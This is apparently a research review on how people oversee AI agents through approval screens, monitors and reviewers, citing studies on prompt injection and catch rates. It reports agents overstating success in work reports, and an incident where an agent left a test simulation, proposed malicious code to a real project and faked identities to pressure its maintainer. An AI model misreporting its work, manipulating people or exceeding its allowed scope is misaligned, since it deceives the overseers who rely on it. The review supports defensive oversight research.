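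A second study found a similar benefit for agents that operate a web browser. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval card that took its details from the form the browser was about to submit, with a second check at the moment of sending. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any approval step, 72% when the approval text came from the web page's own labels, and 0% with the card. However, the simulated approver refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The result therefore shows that the card flagged the attacks, but not whether a person would have acted on the warning.

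### What made little difference

The second device made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues also tested the same card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature, and the results matched ASU's in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because this version offered no standing approvals. However, the experiments never let an attacker take over the machine's display, which is when a separate phone should help. The phone's signature also lets an outsider, such as the auditor, check later which action the manager's phone approved. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, proposes a format for such records.

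ASU allows one pending card per session, limits the rate of requests and locks out an agent after three refusals, but flooding the approver with requests still often worked. Against a simulated approver who sometimes missed a difference, flooding always succeeded without these limits and succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time with them. Each request that reached the approver was another chance for a mistake, and approval fatigue could make mistakes more likely.

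### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers usually build an approval step on a runtime, the software framework that runs the agent's loop and can pause it for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK. They tested nine and examined the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, had no built-in approval step, and they couldn't measure every property in the others.

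| Property | Runtimes assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs exactly what the user approved | 8 | 3 did, 1 did in part, 4 did not |
| Uses each approval only once | 7 | 2 did, 5 could repeat the action after returning to an earlier saved state |
| Limits the number of pending approvals | 7 | None did |
| Produces a signed record that an outsider can check | 9, from their code and documentation | None did |

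Three ran exactly what the user had approved: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the code approval step in Microsoft's AutoGen, and the software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In the other four, someone other than the approver could change the action after approval. The single-use problem could also matter without an attacker. If the invoice agent crashed after a payment and restarted from an earlier saved state, it might pay the cleaning firm again under the same approval.

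These runtimes generally handle approvals inside the agent's own process, so an attacker who controls that process can also reach the approval. The researchers therefore didn't need a test for the first of their two conditions.

The audit covers what each runtime provides by default, in versions that may soon be out of date. The researchers did not test the approval steps in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Developers can fix several of the weaknesses themselves by creating the card from the actual call, giving each approval a unique number and letting only a trusted service restart a paused agent. Separate payment systems can provide some of this protection. In the researchers' tests, Google's Agent Payments Protocol refused to let an agent switch to a payee or currency outside the terms the user had signed. But it enforces a total budget only if the developer keeps a running total of the payments.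 Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget can together exceed it.

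## What reviewers need to see

Even when the executor does exactly what the manager approved, the manager may have approved something harmful because the screen left out important facts, often from earlier steps.

### A harmless-looking email

Suppose the accounts manager asks the invoice agent to reconcile the month's invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An instruction that a supplier hid in a note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to email the file to the auditor. The company lets the agent send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A card that trusted software computes from the call would show all this correctly, and the manager would still have no reason to refuse.

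*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the source of this example, calls this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by reading the action together with earlier steps. The manager can catch a local violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, from an accurate view of the action itself. To catch a cumulative one, the manager also needs to know what the user forbade and how the agent made the file. Such a violation could also happen without an attacker, if the agent attached the wrong file by mistake.

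### Four displays, 960 decisions

The same paper reports an experiment on how much a better display helps. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four displays. Each participant made decisions on 12 actions that an agent had proposed, six harmful and six harmless. The scenarios had up to 12 steps and covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

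The first display briefly described the action, like a conventional approval prompt. The second added the exact details of the call. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. It showed the user's restriction as a quotation, the exact action, and a one- or two-sentence explanation of what the action would do given the earlier steps. For `report.csv`, the explanation was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. The display did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction. Reviewers could also open the log entries supporting the explanation.

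| Display | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Exact action, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

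Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first display and the third. The paper gives no interval for this difference. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range of 10 to 35 points, but the true range is wider because each person made several decisions.

The evidence that better organisation helps is weaker. People approved 39 of 120 harmful actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence display may prevent many harmful approvals or none. Its clearest advantage over the log was that it saved about five seconds per decision.

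Reviewers also refused more harmless actions as the displays became more detailed. This explains only part of the improvement, because approvals of harmful actions fell by about 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, and approvals of harmless ones by only about 6. But half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, whereas nearly all of the invoice agent's 80 daily payments and emails should be harmless. If the manager refused harmless items at the same rate as these volunteers, the consequence display would lead to about 11 wrong refusals a day, instead of about 7 with the short description. At the median pace, approvals would take the manager 22 minutes a day with the short description, 44 with the consequence display and 51 with the log.

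The consequence display did not help people catch the violations that were hardest to follow, which depended on a chain of several steps. For example, an agent might copy the invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turn the spreadsheet into a PDF and put the PDF in a folder that it later shares. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful actions with the consequence display and 7 of 30 with the log, though 30 decisions per display is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead, but haven't tested either.

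### The monitor behind the display

The experiment used correct consequence statements. In practice, software has to work them out, and the display won't show any violation the software misses.

The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks what the agent used to make each file. It never relies on the agent's account. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain anything the agent read to make it:

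```
sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …
```

This errs on the side of caution. A genuine file of summary totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor must also check how the agent made the file. It then compares the result with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, when part of the record is missing, "unknown".

The monitor detected 107 of 120 harmful test actions (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. The harmful actions were scripted variants of 24 basic attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate attacks.

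The researchers also had the monitor block every violation and every unknown automatically, without a human reviewer. With an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the share of attacked runs in which the agent took a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the block and 104 without it. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

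The researchers removed parts of the monitor one at a time to learn which mattered. It found 60.0% of cumulative violations without the links between files, and 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's instructions, it found 37.5% and raised more false alarms, because whether the auditor may receive raw rows depends on what the manager said, and a general warning about sensitive files would not have been enough to settle that.

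The monitor also needs a complete record. When the researchers hid part of the record, it found 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. An invoice company may have similar gaps in its record if its bank, mail server and file store keep separate logs. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all.

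### Long records and false confidence

A company without such a monitor might show the manager everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

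In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 had the wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Most participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

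The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the kind of summary mattered. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An invoice agent, for example, can follow all five steps in the right order and still compare the invoice with last month's purchase order.

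In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking on it showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

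Accuracy barely changed. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the ordinary one. The paper's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. But the new display made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

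The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's record, so participants saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The Cumulative Consent Ledger drew on an independent record and left the verdict to the reviewer. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. These differences might explain the contrasting results, but the two experiments also used different tasks and participants. Neither experiment tested what people do when a consequence statement is wrong.

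### What agents leave out of their reports

The green ticks raise the question of how far a reviewer can rely on an agent's report on its own work. The best evidence comes from the reports coding agents write at the end of a task. These aren't approval prompts, but a manager reviewing the invoice queue at five o'clock may well start with a similar report.

Such reports leave out most of what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. These omissions alone are not a fault, since a report has to be shorter than the log.

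More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A manager who had approved the plan could take such a report as confirmation that the agent had followed it. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether coding agents' reports leave out facts that matter. They asked a language model 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. It answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports alone and 92.7% from the full record. The gap was almost as large for questions that two other models judged relevant to supervising the work. One agent found that its change could cause a server error for certain users after a password change, but its reports didn't explain when this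 would happen.

The report often mentioned a fact but gave too little detail to be useful. Adding another brief mention didn't help the reader answer the questions, while adding evidence from the record raised the score by about 19 points. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. The invoice agent might likewise be able to explain how it made `report.csv`, but the manager would first have to suspect a problem with the file.

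### What agents get wrong in their reports

Agents' reports on their work also contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records and found that 37.2% had at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved.

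Agents that make unsupported claims of success have often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Another reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output to a line that showed only that the check had run. Similarly, an invoice agent could report that it had paid all 40 suppliers because it had drafted 40 payments, even if the bank had rejected three.

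Inaccurate reports may remain a problem as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done, and found inaccurate reports in 22.6% of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less common, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the records. These numbers are small, but the manager should probably check "all payments match" more carefully than "I couldn't find the order for invoice 8817".

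Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The model used in the detector found only 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers recommend the detector as an aid to the reviewer.

### Should the agent's explanation be on the screen?

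The agent's explanation shouldn't be the main evidence for an approval. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, one attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no reviewer could have used the descriptions to tell them apart.

It is less clear whether the explanation does harm when the facts are also on the screen. It misled the simulated approver who trusted it but did not mislead the language models, and nobody has tested which of them a busy accounts manager resembles. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people and found that users' oversight of agents often lapses without their noticing, which is a reason not to count on the manager to ignore a persuasive explanation.

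Removing the explanation can also deprive reviewers of useful information. If the cleaning firm bills £4,650 instead of £4,200, the agent may be able to point to an extra visit that the purchase order doesn't mention. The manager can then ask a colleague whether the visit took place. A sensible compromise is to keep the explanation in a labelled box, as ASU's approval card does, and use it for reasons that aren't in the record.

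Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state its evidence, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. The invoice agent would write "The amount matches the purchase order. I haven't checked whether the cleaning took place" instead of "Invoice verified". The manager would then know what is left to check, but the researchers haven't tested whether such wording improves people's decisions.

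### A screen for the auditor's email

For the email with `report.csv`, a screen that follows this research might look like this:

```
Your instruction:   "summary totals only"
Action:             email report.csv to auditor@firm.example
Effect:             sends the auditor raw invoice rows
Evidence:           step 3: read the invoice rows        [open]
                    step 4: copied them to report.csv    [open]
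Missing records:    none
Assumptions:        all of this month's invoices are in
Can you undo it?    No

Agent's explanation (may be false):
Sending the auditor this month's report.
```

The evidence for each part varies:

| Part of the screen | Evidence that it helps | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action, taken from the call | Harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% among volunteers, and language models caught far more attacks | Moderate |
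| User's instruction and earlier steps | Harmful approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5%, but the experiment added both at once | Moderate |
| Statement of the combined effect | Decisions were faster, but the interval for harmful approvals includes zero | Weak |
| Links to the evidence | Both new displays included them, but neither study tested them separately | Weak |
| Missing records | The monitor can identify gaps, but nobody has tested how people respond to them | Untested with people |
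| Agent's assumptions | Participants in small studies valued them and sometimes used them to find errors | Weak |
| Whether the user can undo the action | Salerno and colleagues suggested it after interviews and a survey | Untested |
| Agent's explanation, with a warning | It made little difference to language models but misled a simulated approver | Unclear for people |

The parts of the screen with the best evidence also give reviewers the most to read. The invoice company could keep the full screen for new accounts, large bills and files that leave the company, and use a shorter one for routine payments. The shorter screen should still show the exact action and recent payments to the same supplier, since the manager needs both to notice the cleaning firm's duplicate bill.

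## How often reviewers catch dangerous actions, and under what conditions

A clear screen helps only if the manager reads it, and almost every invoice in the five o'clock queue will be legitimate. Several experiments have measured how often people notice the exception, with results ranging from under 10% to almost 90%. The range is wide because the experiments put people in very different situations and counted different things as noticing.

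### When prompts are routine

The 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced Claude Code's new default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

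Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but so might differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

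The testers also had little reason to worry about a bad command, since the code wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study. People guarding their own company's payments might do better. Anthropic also had a product to defend, because it was announcing a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without that false alarm rate, it is hard to know how much judgement the 13.6% reflects, since a tester who refused about one prompt in seven at random would have stopped about as many dangerous commands.

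There is little reason to expect users to pay close attention outside the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, so nobody is there to catch a dangerous action. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

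Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Of these developers, 61% often did so for some type of action, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look.

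Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These answers are self-reported and don't show how often reviewers catch dangerous actions.

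### When people expect danger

People do much better when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from more than 40,000 rounds of a browser game, covering 409,000 decisions, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players about them.

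Mean accuracy was 66.3%. The post equates this with missing one threat in three, although accuracy usually includes decisions about harmless commands as well. The miss rates for each type of threat are easier to interpret:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Delete every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a malicious scheduled task | 23.8% |
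| Sending data out or running unknown code | Install a package with a deceptively misspelled name | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Open a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players approved one threat, `npm run analyze`, 64.7% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project, which in the game sent data to an outside address. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, but most players either didn't read them or didn't recognise the danger. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out. An accounts manager would face the same problem if a prompt said only "run the month-end routine".

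Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked the deletion of a folder of generated files 45% of the time, although programmers routinely delete and rebuild such folders. A reviewer can catch every threat by refusing everything, but this also blocks all legitimate work. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

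These players were volunteers trying to score points, and the game's author cautions that threats are much rarer in real work. But more conventional experiments with frequent threats also found higher catch rates than Anthropic did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* simulated a day in which seven of 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Participants, who had no software background, stopped about 60% of those seven when they reviewed every action. In the four-display study, half of the actions were harmful, and people stopped 45% of those even with the shortest description.

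### When the agent deceives its user

An attacker may also use an agent to mislead the person working with it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice. In a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help. Every task contained an attack. In a hiring task, a hidden note in one applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. In a travel task, a tampered tool made the agent inflate the price of a competitor's tickets.

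The participants didn't approve or refuse individual actions. After finishing, they answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general notice about risks at the start, the researchers report two rates:

- 8.6% noticed something, which includes anyone who answered "unsure" as well as "yes".
- 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. The paper mostly uses the figure in this sense, though it once calls it a perception rate.

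Neither figure measures how often participants caught the attack. A participant who answered "unsure" may still have hired the attacker's candidate, and one who chose a different candidate for an unrelated reason would not count as having noticed.

Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants. With the general notice, 6.8% of experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, the rates were 0.0% and 8.1%. In a task about judging an applicant's code, they were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and trusted the process behind it. So few people noticed anything that these differences are weak evidence that experts do worse, but they do suggest that expertise offers little protection against this kind of attack. Participants who felt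 sure they could spot problems with AI did no better than the less confident, noticing 8.0% of the attacks compared with 8.9%.

### When people check but miss the error

Some reviewers try hard and still miss errors. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent while wearing smart glasses that tracked their gaze. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had an error that the checks didn't detect in the remaining two. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

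Participants easily identified the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

In one accounting task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

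Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those 65, they took only general steps, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced a result that exposed the error. But in five of the 35 they didn't realise what the result meant, and in another four they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

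In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of those who failed didn't know it. Neither their eye movements nor their heart rate reliably predicted a miss, so a company couldn't simply use sensors to detect when a reviewer had stopped paying attention.

Unlike in HAT-Lab, skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The results may differ because programming skill helps people find faults in code but does less to reveal that someone has tampered with an agent's sources. Similarly, an experienced bookkeeper might spot a miscalculated tax amount but miss hidden text in an invoice.

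### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main results.

| Study | What people did | How often something was wrong | Caught or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved commands while coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Approved commands in a timed game | About 34% of commands | 65% to 88%, depending on the type |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Approved each action in a simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
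| Li and colleagues | Worked with an agent and later reported anything odd | Every task | 8.6% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Checked and corrected an agent's code | A hidden error in one task in three | 39% |

Reviewers catch more dangerous actions when the danger is easier to see, which two of the studies tested directly. The same group of players caught far more of the obviously destructive commands than of the attacks inside familiar scripts, and the same programmers found errors easily when a check failed. The invoice manager should therefore be more likely to refuse a payment of £420,000 to the cleaning firm than a second payment of £4,200.

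The frequency of threats probably affects the catch rate too, but none of these studies varied it. People caught a far larger share in the game, where a third of the commands were threats, than in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one, but the two also differed in many other ways. People noticed the smallest share in HAT-Lab, even though every task contained an attack, so frequent threats don't guarantee a high catch rate.

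Better evidence comes from older research on people who watch for rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the main finding of that research, that people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Psychologists call the effect of rarity the low-prevalence effect when it occurs in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. It is partly a reasonable response to experience, since a manager who has approved 1,000 honest invoices has good reason to expect the next one to be honest. If one payment or email in 1,000 were harmful, a manager who reviewed 80 a day would see a harmful one about every two and a half weeks. The catch rate from a game with a threat in every third prompt therefore probably overstates what an accounts department would catch.

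Warnings may explain another part of the gap, since the game told players to look for attacks, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know what the study was about. This is again a comparison between studies, but HAT-Lab randomly assigned participants different warnings, and stronger warnings raised the share of people who noticed something.

It is unclear whether reviewers catch more errors when they spend more time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The extra time may have gone into checking carefully or into repairing the error after finding it. The game put every player under time pressure, so it had no unhurried group for comparison.

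No study varied what the reviewer stood to lose. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked more when the stakes were high. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These developers did not necessarily have more to lose themselves, since the harm could fall on the public.

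### Habit and misplaced trust

People miss dangers even on a good screen partly because of habituation: they pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Approval fatigue is partly a form of habituation. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a company shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust. Players of the approval game showed a similar pattern on a small scale. They improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, although the approaching deadline may also have hurried them.

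Reviewers can also miss dangerous actions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces even when it is wrong. It can affect a well-rested reviewer on the first prompt of the day. This may be why Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect.

Long experience with automation makes the problem worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists research on this going back to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need to do it. If the invoice agent matches every order for two years, the manager may forget how to match orders and become less able to spot the agent's mistakes.

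### Fewer prompts and better warnings

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers less often, as risk tiers do, but Anthropic's results suggest that most dangerous commands would still get through. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in the catch rate during a session, keeping reviewers fresh would raise the rate only from about 5% to about 17%.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful either. Participants who wrote standing rules for the simulated day received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, yet about 60% of the excessive actions went through, compared with about 40% under full review. Participants approved 133 of those 148 actions themselves, and their rules allowed the other 15 automatically. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that asking less often caused the worse result.

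Warnings that interrupt people have better support. HAT-Lab compared three kinds:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the work when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the first group remembered seeing the notice. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because the paper's figures for the number of people in each group are inconsistent.

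The alert helped most when people could easily check what was wrong. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. With the alert, the share reached only 15% for emails and travel bookings, which took more work to verify. A warning such as "this payment may be risky" would give the invoice manager little to act on. A more useful warning would be "The bank details differ from last month's. Call the supplier on the number on file," because the manager could then settle the question in two minutes.

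Such an alert depends on software that can recognise suspicious output. Participants who saw one of the two stronger warnings but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. People would also get used to frequent false alerts, as they do to other prompts.

### Planted errors and training

A company can test how well its own reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. The invoice company might add a fake bill with altered bank details to the queue, as long as its software discards the payment even if the manager approves it. Unlike the experiments, this would measure how often the manager catches errors during real work.

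Getting a useful figure would take a while. If the company planted one bad invoice each working day and the manager caught 10 of the first 20, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The fake invoices would also have to resemble real attacks. If they all used the same invented supplier, the manager could learn to spot only that name.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the failure and the hidden error. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, an error planted in the morning would do little to help reviewers catch a real one late in the afternoon.

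Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of duties or more training. They also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the skills they need to judge it. The proposals draw on earlier research into automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. The researchers warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

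The evidence on training favours practice over general advice. Developers who knew about past incidents were no more careful, and participants in HAT-Lab who said they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing their results. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Because all participants received this feedback, the improvement may have come from practice alone. Their confidence was no more accurate than before.

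The HAT-Lab study suggests that simulated attacks could serve as training. Among participants who saw one of the stronger warnings and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. The study didn't track whether they actually were.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more dangerous actions than one, but how many more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each independently catches half of the bad payments, together they catch 75%. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch only about 25%. Both figures are optimistic if the reviewers see the same incomplete screen, or if each relies on the other to check properly. None of the studies above tested pairs of reviewers.

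An incident in July 2026 shows how a second person can help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond the simulation and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It then invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused the change.

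SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that an outsider examined the proposed change and warned the maintainer that it was malicious. The agent argued back, then used a second account to pose as another user who had reviewed the change and supported it. The outsider began to doubt their own finding, but ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was dangerous.

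AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. A single refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, particularly since a successful attack might have gone unreported. The outsider tested the code itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The invoice company's second reviewer should likewise phone the supplier or open the original order, because rereading the manager's screen would add little. The agent's false endorsement is also a reason to verify the second reviewer's identity.

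### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

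Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the survey and HAT-Lab both suggest that awareness of a risk alone does little to change people's behavior. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so a company could give its reviewers all the required information and controls without knowing how many bad decisions they stop.

The law requires a second reviewer for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

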